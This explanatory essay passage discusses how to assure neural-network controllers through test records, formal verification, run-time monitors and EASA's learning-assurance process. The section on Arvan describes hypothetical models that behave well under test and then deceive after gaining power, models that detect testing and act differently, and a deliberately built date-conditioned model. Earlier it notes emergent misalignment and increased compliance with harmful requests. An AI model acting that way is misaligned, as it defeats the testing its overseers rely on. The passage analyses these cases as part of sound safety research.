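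Xing and colleagues think this explains why controllers trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes, often fail in new settings. The collection's parts come from different places and hardly overlap, so a million episodes can leave a controller with the same ambiguity as 10,000 level landings. Xing and colleagues recommend varying and mixing the conditions instead of just collecting more episodes.

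### Whether larger models still do this

Larger models trained on more varied data can still have such habits. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes 124 misleading patterns in questions about images of real-world scenes. In tests on 15 large models, even the best often relied on these patterns. Extra training on synthetic examples helped the models with patterns they had not seen before but lowered their overall performance. According to *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), language models likewise rely on accidental links between sentence structure and subject matter. The paper covers no reasoning models, and it describes its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 as speculative because nobody outside the companies could confirm what was in the training data. The models in both papers are now more than a year old.

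Size does seem to help models trained from different seeds agree. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word predictions of language models that differed only in their seeds. After diverging earlier in training, the larger models grew more alike again late in training, while the smaller ones did not. But agreement was less reliable for infrequent words, and rare inputs are usually the worrying ones in a safety case.

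In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied how well people can predict what a model will do outside its training data. They trained or prompted three language models to show one of 24 traits and measured the effect on the others. Some side effects were unwelcome. For example, training for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The best predictor of the side effects of training on example answers was the effect of the same training on other models, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Claude Opus 5.5, which saw a description of the experiment but no results, reached only about 0.35. Hunter and colleagues conclude that generalisation "remains hard to predict". But the correlation of 0.71 also means that different models tend to extend their training in similar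 ways, which would be very unlikely if training picked arbitrarily among all the rules that fit the data.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a more optimistic result for a narrower case. Researchers had already found that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start to misbehave on unrelated subjects. The paper reports that this spread is highly predictable from the model's internal activity before the extra training. Prompts that the model represented as very different from the bad examples were less affected. This method requires access to the model's internals, which gives some support to the view that behaviour alone is not enough.

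### Arvan's argument that testing cannot show alignment

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, has built a more ambitious argument on Goodman's riddle. His target is AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a 2025 opinion article in Scientific American, he compares two rules that a large language model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every test before that date would have fitted both rules. No model gained such power on that date, but the argument works equally well with a later one.

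Arvan reasons that a language model can meet an endless variety of situations, but researchers can test only a finite number of them. For every aligned rule that fits the results, infinitely many misaligned rules fit them too. He concludes that no amount of testing can show that a model is aligned, and that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment. He thinks studying a model's internal workings cannot help either, because researchers would again be generalising from a finite number of observations.

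He is right that more than one rule can fit the results of a finite set of tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a more careful version of this claim. The proof assumes that a model can detect signs that it is being tested and is flexible enough to behave differently in response. Good test results then show only that the model belongs to a group of models that behave well under test, some of which may behave badly elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro adds that testing is still informative. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for a similar situation, in which two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour outside it.

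A language model could also follow the kind of rule Arvan describes, since it can often read the date in its input, unlike the landing network. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model that improved on tasks marked with one year but still did badly on tasks marked with later years. They do not expect natural failures to resemble it closely.

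The argument goes wrong when Arvan infers the probability of misaligned rules from their number. Infinitely many rules can have a small total probability. For example, if the first misaligned rule on a list has a probability of 0.5%, the next 0.25%, the next 0.125%, and so on forever, the total is 1%. To show that misalignment is likely, Arvan would need a reason beyond the number of these rules to think that training tends to produce them.

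Arvan's reasoning also applies to cases where its conclusion is wrong. In *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the questioner points out that the evidence for gravity equally fits theories in which gravity stops next year. The questioner thinks that people may safely prefer the simplest theory of nature but not the simplest account of a language model. Someone replies with the example of a computer chip's division circuit. Nobody could test every pair of numbers in a lifetime, and in 1994 a fault in Intel's divider led to a recall that cost $475 million. Intel then turned to mathematical proof and, according to the reply, has since avoided another major recall over a design mistake. Arvan's argument would have implied that nobody could ever be sure a divider works. The comparison is limited because "act on human values" lacks the exact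 definition that "divide correctly" has.

Arvan's own proposal faces the same difficulty. He recommends treating AI systems like people, with policing and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But a model could respond to deterrents until a certain date and then stop, and no finite record of obedience would rule this out. If past experience can justify relying on deterrents, it can also justify giving some weight to tests.

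### What makes some rivals less likely

Goodman's answer to his own riddle was entrenchment. People have used "green" successfully in many past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue", and he thought this history made "green" the better word to project. This is a plausible description of how people reason, but it is less useful for the landing network. Pilots and engineers have long used both height and distance in their predictions, so both rules are well entrenched. Entrenchment also depends on people's habits, and training might produce a network that follows a rule people have no word for.

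A more relevant reply is that training tends to produce simple functions. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) repeatedly gave a small network random weights and recorded which function it computed on seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 10³⁸, such functions. If all of them had been equally likely, the same one would almost never have come up twice, but simple functions came up many times. One proposed explanation is that a simple function corresponds to many more settings of the weights, so training is more likely to arrive at one. A rule that lands the aircraft well until some arbitrary combination of readings makes it dive would usually be complicated, which is a reason to expect training to produce it less often.

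Researchers have not settled what "simple" means here. Nora Belrose, who studies neural networks, has written that she is still trying to characterise networks' bias toward simplicity and would be shocked if it matched Kolmogorov complexity, the standard mathematical measure based on the shortest program that computes a function. A simple rule can also be wrong. Xing and colleagues suggest that robots follow the camera partly because networks learn simpler patterns first, and a change of viewpoint is easier to pick up than a change of wording. Simplicity is a good reason to dismiss most of Arvan's rules, but it gives engineers no reason to prefer the height rule to the distance rule, since each compares one reading with one number.

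Defenders of the record can also point out that a conventional autopilot relies on induction as much as the network does, and that no explanation can rule out grue-like hypotheses about its altimeter and processor, which fit how those parts have behaved so far but predict that they will behave differently later.

An explanation changes which inductions the engineers need. To trust the autopilot on a sloping runway, they can rely on the record of altimeters and processors in thousands of aircraft, over many years and in many kinds of places, whereas for the landing network they have only 10,000 level landings. Learning that the network uses height would let them reject the distance rule and draw on the larger body of evidence about altimeters. They could still be wrong, for instance if the network used height only at normal airspeeds, but they would have fewer rival hypotheses to worry about.

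Once someone has thought of a rival, engineers can often test for it without an explanation. They can feed the landing network the same height with different distances and see whether its command changes. The network takes only four readings, so testing 100 values of each would mean 100 million combinations, which a computer could run through quickly. That makes an explanation less essential for this network than the philosophical argument suggests, although engineers would still have to decide which commands were right. A network that landed by camera would have far too many possible inputs to test this way. Even an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Engineers would have to choose which features to vary, and they would be guessing unless they had some idea of what the network responds to.

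## The view that proofs and run-time limits should replace the record

To look for the distance rule in the landing network, engineers would have to choose which readings to test, leaving every value between them untested. Many computer scientists and control engineers would rather not depend on a sample. With formal verification, they can cover every input in a range. Where they can't prove enough about the network, they add run-time assurance, which lets a simpler component override it.

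### How a program can check every input in a range

Much of the research on verification concerns networks whose non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which replaces every negative sum with zero. A neuron is on when its sum *z* is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which neurons are on, we can replace each ReLU with *z* or 0, and the output becomes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its possible inputs fall into regions with straight edges, and one linear formula gives the output throughout each region.

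Take a network with two neurons and two inputs, *a* and *b*, which can each be anything from 0 to 1:

*y* = ReLU(2*a* − *b*) − ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)

Suppose that *y* must never fall below −0.6. The quickest check is to pass the ranges of the inputs through the network, layer by layer. The first sum lies between −1 and 2, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. The second sum lies between −1 and 1, so the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting gives a range for *y* of −1 to 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove the requirement, because it combines the first neuron's lowest output with the second's highest, which no input can produce. The second neuron's output reaches 1 only when *a* and *b* are both 1, and the first neuron's output is then also 1.

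A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on *a* and *b*, by trapping the bent ReLU graph between straight lines. The second neuron's output is never more than (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2, and the first neuron's is never less than a quarter of 2*a* − *b*. (Any fraction from 0 to 1 would give a valid bound, and a quarter happens to give the best one here.) Therefore

*y* ≥ (2*a* − *b*) ÷ 4 − (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2 = −0.75*b* ≥ −0.75

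This is closer but still not enough. The remaining step is to split the problem into cases by which neurons are on. Within each case, *y* is linear, so its lowest and highest values occur at corners of the region.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Formula for *y* | Lowest *y* | Highest *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | *a* − 2*b* + 1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| On | Off | 2*a* − *b* | 0 | 2 |
| Off | On | 1 − *a* − *b* | −0.5 | 0 |
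| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true range is −0.5 to 2, so the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. If the limit had been −0.4, the same steps would have produced a counterexample, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, which engineers could try on the network.

Larger networks have too many cases to list, so a practical verifier (a program that does this work) splits only where its bounds are still too loose. In the example, if the first neuron is off, then *b* is at least 2*a* and *a* + *b* can't exceed 1.5. The second neuron's output is therefore at most 0.5, which proves the requirement for that case without a second split.

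Engineers could use such a program to check whether the landing network ever starts the flare above 15 metres. If the network follows the distance rule, the verifier could return a counterexample such as a height of 17 metres at 101 metres along the runway, even though no landing in the record combined those readings. To set up this check, the engineers would have to know that the flare should depend on height, but they would not have to think of the distance rule first.

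### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

In 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle only very small networks, some with just 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, applied a new method to prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had been looking up advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which 45 neural networks could replace in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It takes five readings about the two aircraft (their distance apart, speeds and angles) and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

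The Reluplex algorithm avoids checking most of the on-off combinations by extending the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints. It treats the sum entering each neuron and the value leaving it as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the neuron's input-output rule, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits on a neuron, checking the on and off cases separately, only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons left only one possible state for each of the others.

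They tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proven for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | Proven for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proven for 42 networks | 11 hours |
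| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proven for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the one network tested | 11 hours |

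The two properties were false for different reasons. In the last row, the counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 failures in the second row were acceptable, and the property itself poorly described what the engineers wanted. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and may do so even when the other aircraft is far away.

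Verifiers have improved greatly since then. Researchers have compared them every year since 2020 in a public competition that gives every program the same problems and time limits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It combines straight-line bounds, whose slopes it adjusts automatically, with case-splitting on a graphics processor. Three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. The problems included the strong-turn property on which Reluplex had run out of time.

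Size alone is no longer a good guide to what researchers can verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, but these concerned changes to the pixels of particular photographs. It proved only 123 of 200 properties of two small vision transformers (image networks with a more complicated design). Each transformer had just two or three layers, and the properties allowed each pixel to change by no more than 1 part in 255. The people who proposed these problems had removed the easy cases, so the average property of such a network may be easier to prove. On a set of traffic-sign networks, no program proved any property, and the winning program found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems.

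The landing network takes only four readings as input, so it is much closer to ACAS Xu than to an image classifier. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that engineers cannot currently understand machine-learning components well enough to rely mainly on avoiding faults for safety. This is persuasive for large networks but seems too pessimistic for a network with four or five inputs. A verifier can now answer precise questions about such a network in minutes, although engineers may still fail to ask the right ones.

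### From single commands to whole landings

The Reluplex proofs are about the network's advice, and a drone that always gets the right sort of advice could still hit something. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that following the advice would avoid collisions. The landing network has the same gap, because its commands affect its later readings. Engineers call this a closed loop, and they need a mathematical model of the aircraft as well as the network to prove something about it.

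One approach is to calculate every state the aircraft could be in after one step, then every state it could reach from those, and so on. The calculated sets are usually somewhat too large, and the excess can grow with each step. According to Fink and colleagues, most such methods give results only for a limited number of steps. That may be enough for a landing, which lasts less than a minute, but not for a cooling tower that runs all year.

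The other approach is to find a quantity that shrinks at every step, which control engineers call a Lyapunov function. Suppose *x* is the aircraft's distance in metres above or below its intended path, and each second the network's command changes it by *u*, so that the next value is *x* + *u*. An ideal controller would choose *u* = −*x* ÷ 2 and halve the error each time. Suppose a verifier proves that, whenever the error is at most 1 metre, the network's command is within 0.1 metres of the ideal one. Then

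new error ≤ 0.5 × old error + 0.1

An aircraft that starts 1 metre off its path will be at most 0.6 metres off after one second, 0.4 after two and 0.3 after three. This bound keeps shrinking until it is about 0.2 metres. The error never exceeds 1 metre, however long the aircraft flies, so a proof about single commands also covers a flight of any length.

But the guarantee depends on the model, which has no wind. If a gust can move the aircraft by up to *g* metres each second, an aircraft that is 1 metre off its path could be as much as 0.6 + *g* metres off it a second later. The 1-metre guarantee holds only if *g* is no more than 0.4. In stronger gusts, the aircraft could drift more than 1 metre off its path even though the proof contains no mistake.

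The 2026 competition included proofs of this kind. In one set of problems, a network steered a simulated four-rotor drone that moved in two dimensions. The researchers who supplied the problems had trained a second small network to imitate the drone's equations of motion, so that the whole loop consisted of ReLUs. Two programs settled all 80 problems, proving the property in 68. Another set covered control tasks with two to six state variables, and the verifier had to check whether a proposed safety certificate for each task marked out a set of safe states that the machine would never leave. Three programs settled all 12 of these problems, and half of the certificates were wrong.

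These are real closed-loop proofs, but the systems are tiny. The drone problem has 275 weights and six inputs, and its proofs apply to a network that imitates the drone, so someone still has to show that the real drone moves in nearly the same way. Fink and colleagues call building valid certificates for large non-linear networks an active research challenge. For the landing network, the hardest part would probably be modelling the air close to the ground, and the engineers would have to check that model against measurements from past flights. With a proof, they would rely less on the network's record but more on the records of the aircraft and the weather.

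### Requirements that nobody can write down

Suppose a driverless car must brake whenever a pedestrian steps in front of it. To verify that it does, engineers would need a formula that uses pixel values to identify every camera image containing a pedestrian. Nobody can write one, just as nobody could for Goodloe's birds. Chow, Richmond and colleagues point out in *Certified Control*, an MIT-led project, that this is why developers use machine learning for such tasks.

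Researchers usually prove a substitute property called local robustness. They take a photograph that the network labels correctly and prove that the label stays the same if every pixel changes slightly. This is useful when the camera's sensor is noisy. But an image of a pedestrian in a raincoat differs from the photographs used in the proofs by far more than that, so even 10,000 such proofs might not cover the next person to cross the road.

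Another substitute is to describe how images arise. The competition included a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its developers joined it to a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, and several programs settled all 60 problems about it. This approach makes a camera controller almost as easy to verify as one that reads instruments. But the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate. If it never generates old tyre marks, the controller's reaction to them remains unverified.

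Engineers also have to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong answers or invalid counterexamples from the competition's fourth-placed program and one from the winner. Another program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. The organisers count a proof as wrong only if another program finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's proposers had already removed most problems with known counterexamples. The result therefore doesn't establish that the extra 77 proofs are sound. The competition eventually aims to require each program to output a proof that other software can check.

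Rounding is a subtler source of error. Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex could not guarantee correct results for this reason. Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one program could prove a property while another got credit for refuting it. For an aircraft, engineers should verify the network as the flight computer runs it, including the rounding.

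### A monitor and a simpler controller

Run-time assurance requires little proof about the network. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Chow and colleagues explain it as two controllers running side by side. One performs better but is hard to verify, and may be a neural network. The other is conservative, and engineers develop it with well-established methods. The designers first define the safe states, such as those in which the aircraft has not hit anything. They then find the smaller set of states, called the recovery region, from which the conservative controller can always keep the aircraft safe. A monitor leaves the network in control while the aircraft is inside this region and switches to the conservative controller at its edge.

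Suppose the landing network's backup is a simple controller that abandons the landing and climbs away. After it takes over, the engines need one second to respond, and the rate of descent then falls by 2 metres per second every second. An aircraft descending at *s* metres per second will lose this much height before it stops descending:

*s* + *s*² ÷ 4

| Rate of descent when the backup takes over | Height lost before the aircraft stops descending |
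|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 3 m |
| 3 m/s | 5.25 m |
| 4 m/s | 8 m |
| 5 m/s | 11.25 m |

The monitor only has to compare the aircraft's height with this number, plus a margin for the time until its next check. If the network lets the aircraft descend at 5 metres per second, the backup takes over a little above 11.25 metres, whether the network did so because of the distance rule or because of something nobody has thought of. The monitor and the backup are short, hand-written programs with clear requirements, so engineers can develop them under DO-178C at level A. The network's record still shows how often the backup will interrupt a landing, but safety no longer depends mainly on that record.

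Airlines already use a similar arrangement without neural networks. According to Chow and colleagues, the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a secondary one, based on the control laws of the 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. The standards body ASTM International has published a practice, F3269, for using run-time assurance to limit the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions.

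Bloomfield and Rushby defend this approach more generally. They distinguish a "trustworthiness" perspective, in which developers try to make the AI component good enough to rely on, from a "dependability" perspective, in which they trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards. Most real systems would fall between the two. A guard could itself use machine learning if a simpler guard watches it, and the outermost guard would be conventional software.

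### Monitors that need to recognise things

The landing monitor is simple because it needs only a height and a rate of descent. A monitor for a driverless car has to detect whether there is something in the road, which is the problem that led the developers to use a neural network. Chow and colleagues want such a monitor to be verifiable, meaning small enough to check fully; honest, meaning it intervenes only when there is real danger; and sound, meaning it prevents accidents across a wide range of ordinary conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor for a driverless car can't be all three.

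Snow illustrates the difficulty. A lidar scanner measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects, including snowflakes. A simple monitor might brake when more than a tenth of the scanner's points are close to the car, but a motorcycle might account for fewer points than that. If the designers lower the threshold enough to catch the motorcycle, the car may brake for snow on an empty road. They could add software to filter out the snowflakes, but the monitor would then probably be too complicated to verify. Existing systems make different compromises. Automatic emergency braking can act too late to prevent a collision, while systems that use all of the car's perception software can be both honest and sound but are too complex to verify.

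Chow and colleagues propose that the main controller should do the difficult work and the monitor should only check it. Finding an answer is often much harder than checking one, just as it takes longer to find two numbers that multiply to 8,633 than to confirm that 89 × 97 does. The main controller filters out the snow, selects lidar points that lie beyond the car's stopping distance, and sends them to the monitor as a certificate. The monitor checks that the points cover the width and height of the lane and are close enough together to leave no room for an obstacle above a certain size. Each lidar point is evidence of a clear straight line from the scanner to whatever reflected the light. The scanner signs its readings cryptographically so that the controller can't fabricate points.

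They tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The approach is an elegant way to keep the neural network outside the part of the system that engineers must trust. It works best when safety means that a space is empty, which distance measurements can show directly. It is harder to say what evidence would prove that a traffic light is green, and an object small enough to fit between the lidar points could still damage a car. Engineers must also still trust the sensors, because a signature proves that a reading came from the scanner but not that the reading is correct.

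### When the network and the monitor fail together

Suppose the landing network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous error in 1,000. Multiplying these figures is valid only if the monitor's miss rate holds for the errors this network makes. An error would then get past the monitor once in 10 million hours, which would meet the FAA's limit for a hazardous failure but not for a catastrophic one.

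The multiplication is valid only if the monitor misses the network's actual errors no more often than it missed errors in the tests that produced the figure of 1 in 1,000. This assumption can easily fail if the network and the monitor share a sensor. If the altimeter reads 5 metres too high, then even with both programs working as designed, the network starts the flare too late, and the monitor calculates from the same reading that the aircraft still has plenty of room.

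Let *c* be the share of the network's errors that come from a bad reading that also misleads the monitor. The monitor misses all of these and one in 1,000 of the rest, so the rate of unprotected errors per hour is

(1 ÷ 10,000) × (*c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ 1,000)

| Share of errors with a common cause | Chance that the monitor misses an error | Unprotected errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1 in 10 million hours |
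| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 in 5 million hours |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1 in 910,000 hours |
| 5% | 5.1% | 1 in 196,000 hours |
| 20% | 20.1% | 1 in 50,000 hours |

If even one error in a hundred has a common cause, the system is eleven times worse than the simple multiplication suggests. Giving the monitor its own altimeter helps, but a second altimeter of the same design may misread the same runway in the same way. The weather can also link the failures. A violent gust may be unlike anything in the network's training data and also push the aircraft down faster than the designers assumed when they calculated the recovery region. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, difficult conditions can make both programs fail at once.

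Operating experience would reveal the common causes very slowly. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than one error in 1,000, engineers would need to see it catch about 3,000 network errors without a miss. At one error in 10,000 hours, this would take 30 million hours, as long as directly testing the claim about 1 in 10 million hours. The monitor therefore doesn't shorten testing in service. Engineers can save time only by deliberately creating errors in a simulator or by proving that the monitor catches every error its sensors report correctly. The possibility of such a proof is the main reason to keep the monitor simple. A proof would leave the sensors and the model of the aircraft as the main remaining sources of misses, and engineers have long experience of how altimeters fail.

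A monitor can also cause accidents by intervening when it shouldn't. Suppose it wrongly takes over once in 1,000 hours, and one wrongful takeover in 10,000 ends in an accident. These accidents would happen once in 10 million hours, doubling the total in the best row of the table. Bloomfield and Rushby list the crashes involving MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, among the accidents that arise from unexpected interactions between parts of a system. MCAS shows how an automatic correction can go wrong, although it did not monitor a neural network. A faulty sensor gave a false reading that the nose was too high, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

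### Where there is no safe fallback

Simplex works only if the backup can reach a safe state. For trains this is usually easy, and Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure is a failed train that comes to a halt. A car can also stop, but stopping suddenly on a motorway is dangerous. Handing control to the driver is unreliable, because people who have had nothing to do for an hour are slow to notice a problem.

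An aircraft can't stop in the air, and near the ground the landing network's backup can't always climb away either. An aircraft descending at only 1 metre per second needs 1.25 metres of height to climb away without touching the runway. Every landing passes below that height, so a monitor that always required the option to climb would never let the aircraft land. For the final seconds, the backup would have to be able to complete the landing.

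A conventional automatic landing system could do this, but only in conditions it can handle. Suppose it can land in crosswinds of up to 25 knots and the manufacturer wants approval for the neural network up to 35 knots. In a 30-knot crosswind, the monitor might correctly detect a mistake by the network but have no other controller that could land the aircraft. Simplex can therefore support approval up to 25 knots, where the network may save fuel or land more smoothly than the old system. Between 25 and 35 knots, where an airline would have most reason to want the network, the manufacturer would have to rely on the network's record and on what it could prove about the network itself.

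## The view that the development process should be certified

Some people would base approval mainly on how the manufacturer built the network, much as authorities already approve conventional software by checking how its developers worked. An authority can examine this even when the network must land an aircraft in a 30-knot crosswind and no backup could do so. It can ask whether the training data included crosswinds that strong, who checked the data, and whether the final test reused landings the network had already encountered.

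The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed this view in detail under the name "learning assurance". This is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in a learning process, so that the trained model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and works well enough on new or disturbed inputs. According to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*, the framework came out of a joint study with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up. EASA set out the framework's objectives in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper is not binding, but manufacturers can use it to prepare an application.

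### The steps of the W

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from the aircraft's needs to detailed requirements and code, then up the right side through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. The table shows the landing network's path through the W.

| Step | What the developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
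| Operating domain and requirements | List the conditions and what the network must achieve in them | Crosswinds up to 35 knots on dry runways, 20 on wet ones |
| Data requirements | State what the data must cover and how accurate they must be | Heights accurate to 10 cm, landings in every range of crosswind |
| Data preparation | Collect, check and divide the data | Three separate sets of landings |
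| Training | Choose a layout and adjust the weights | Several candidates, one of which they keep |
| Verification of the trained network | Measure its performance on data it has not met, and its response to disturbances | A million new simulated landings, some with sensor noise |
| Implementation | Convert the network for the flight computer | The same landings run on both versions |
| System tests | Check the requirements on the complete system | Simulator sessions and test flights |

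Whether this process would catch the distance rule depends mostly on the first step. EASA asks developers to list the operating conditions for the whole system and then again, usually more narrowly, for the learned part. The second list can include features of the sensors, such as blur in a camera image, and the range of one condition can depend on another. If the list includes runway slope, the developers need data from sloping runways, and a network that follows the distance rule will land badly on those runways. If the list omits slope, the developers can complete every later step perfectly and still deliver that network. As a safeguard, EASA calls for specialists to review the list for correctness and completeness. Aviation has many people who could do this well, but they will catch the omission only if one of them thinks of slope.

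A longer list of conditions also needs far more data. If the developers list five conditions and divide each into ten ranges, there are 100,000 combinations, and a million landings spread evenly would provide ten for each. Adding slope as a sixth condition would leave one landing per combination.

The data should also be complete, covering the whole domain, and representative, with conditions appearing about as often as in real operation, but these two requirements conflict. In *MLEAP*, the 2024 report of a two-year research project for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off, because developers have to over-represent rare cases for a network to learn them.

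Suppose violent gusts occur on one landing in 10,000. A representative million landings would contain only 100 of them, so the developers build a test set in which half of the million landings have violent gusts. The network fails on 500 of these and on none of the calm ones. Its failure rate in the test is 1 in 2,000, but gusts are much rarer in service, so the rate they would cause there is

1 ÷ 10,000 × 500 ÷ 500,000 = 1 in 10 million landings

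This figure is only as accurate as the estimate of how often violent gusts occur. If they occur on one landing in 1,000, the rate is ten times higher. The calm landings also add uncertainty, since 500,000 without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6 in a million at 95% confidence.

Galibert and colleagues reviewed more than 80 references on data quality and tried the most promising methods on aviation data. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, but no method they tested isolated even a few of them, and all the results needed expert interpretation. They point out that an objective measurement would require knowing the full extent and distribution of whatever the data describe. For landings, that would mean already knowing how often every kind of weather occurs at every airport.

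### Keeping the final test honest

Developers use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare candidate networks. They keep the test set for the final evaluation. EASA wants the three sets to be separate and independent, and a test score would not reveal whether they are.

Suppose the landing network has memorised its training landings and gets all of them right, but fails on 2% of new ones. If half of the test landings are copies of training landings, the test will give a failure rate of 1%. Repeating the test would give the same result, so an auditor could discover the mistake only by checking where each landing came from. This is probably the best argument for examining the process, because even someone who cares only about the finished network needs to know whether its test results can be trusted. EASA expects strict independence between training and test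 data for more critical functions, but suggests that developers of less critical ones might be allowed some overlap.

The developers also have to document how they produced each version of the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe keeping records from the collection of raw data through the training runs to the deployed model, so that engineers can look for the cause of an anomaly. These records can show, for example, that the data included no winter landings, but they can't show what a particular weight is for.

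### What a generalisation bound can promise

A network usually does better on its training data than on new data, and the difference is called the generalisation gap. In objective LM-04, EASA asks developers to provide a generalisation bound, which is a numerical upper limit on this gap.

Hoeffding's inequality can't provide a bound on the network's error rate directly from the training data, because it assumes that the developers fixed the network before they saw the data, but training adjusts the weights to fit that data. Similarly, if a thousand people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, one of them will probably get all ten right without being any better than the rest at predicting coin tosses.

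The simplest remedy is to allow for every network that training could have produced. If there are *M* of them, the chance that at least one has a misleading score is no more than *M* times the chance for a single network:

P(some network has a gap of ε or more) ≤ 2*M*e^(−2*n*ε²)

Here *n* is the number of training landings, which must again be independent draws from one distribution. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a margin of ε = √(ln(40*M*) ÷ (2*n*)). A network with *W* weights, each stored in 8 bits, has 256^*W* possible settings, so the margin grows with the number of weights. The table lists this margin for a million training landings.

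| Number of weights | Largest gap, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 5.3 percentage points |
| 13,000 (about the size of one ACAS Xu network) | 19 percentage points |
| 1 million | 167 percentage points |

The last bound is useless, since no failure rate can exceed 100%. Large networks often generalise much better than this, so the bound is correct but very loose.

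Galibert and colleagues compared several published bounds on small examples and then on aviation tasks, including ACAS Xu, transcribing air traffic control messages and finding damage in photographs of aircraft. For moderately sized networks, the bounds could be precise enough to give some confidence that the behaviour seen in tests would persist. For deep networks, the results were inconclusive. Some measures based on the size of the weights even gave worse values for networks that generalised better. The report recommends supplementing the bounds with simulation, statistical tests and analysis of the errors.

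An independent test gives a tighter limit than the simple bound. If the developers freeze the network and then test it on a million new landings, Hoeffding's margin is 0.14 percentage points, however many weights the network has. If there are no failures, the rule of three lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to 3 in a million. That is still about 1,500 times the target for catastrophic failures, which is 2 in a billion landings. The record's defenders use the same calculation, but with landings that happened to occur instead of landings that the developers planned. Learning assurance therefore makes a test record much more trustworthy, but it doesn't make the record long enough for level A.

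### Why EASA initially excludes levels A and B

EASA's concept paper says that the agency will initially approve only applications in which the learned part contains nothing at level A or B, the highest levels. EASA gives as reasons that there has been little experience of applying the guidance in operation and that nobody has established an acceptable way to meet some difficult objectives at those levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that being one component of a larger system does not by itself lower a network's level.

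The exclusion would rule out the landing network, no matter how carefully its makers developed it. The reduced version, which only advises pilots during the approach, would be eligible because an error could cause a major failure at worst, which corresponds to level C.

A monitor with a conventional backup would not necessarily avoid the limit. EASA lists this arrangement as one way to reduce the risk that remains when developers only partly meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability, but does not let them use it to make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

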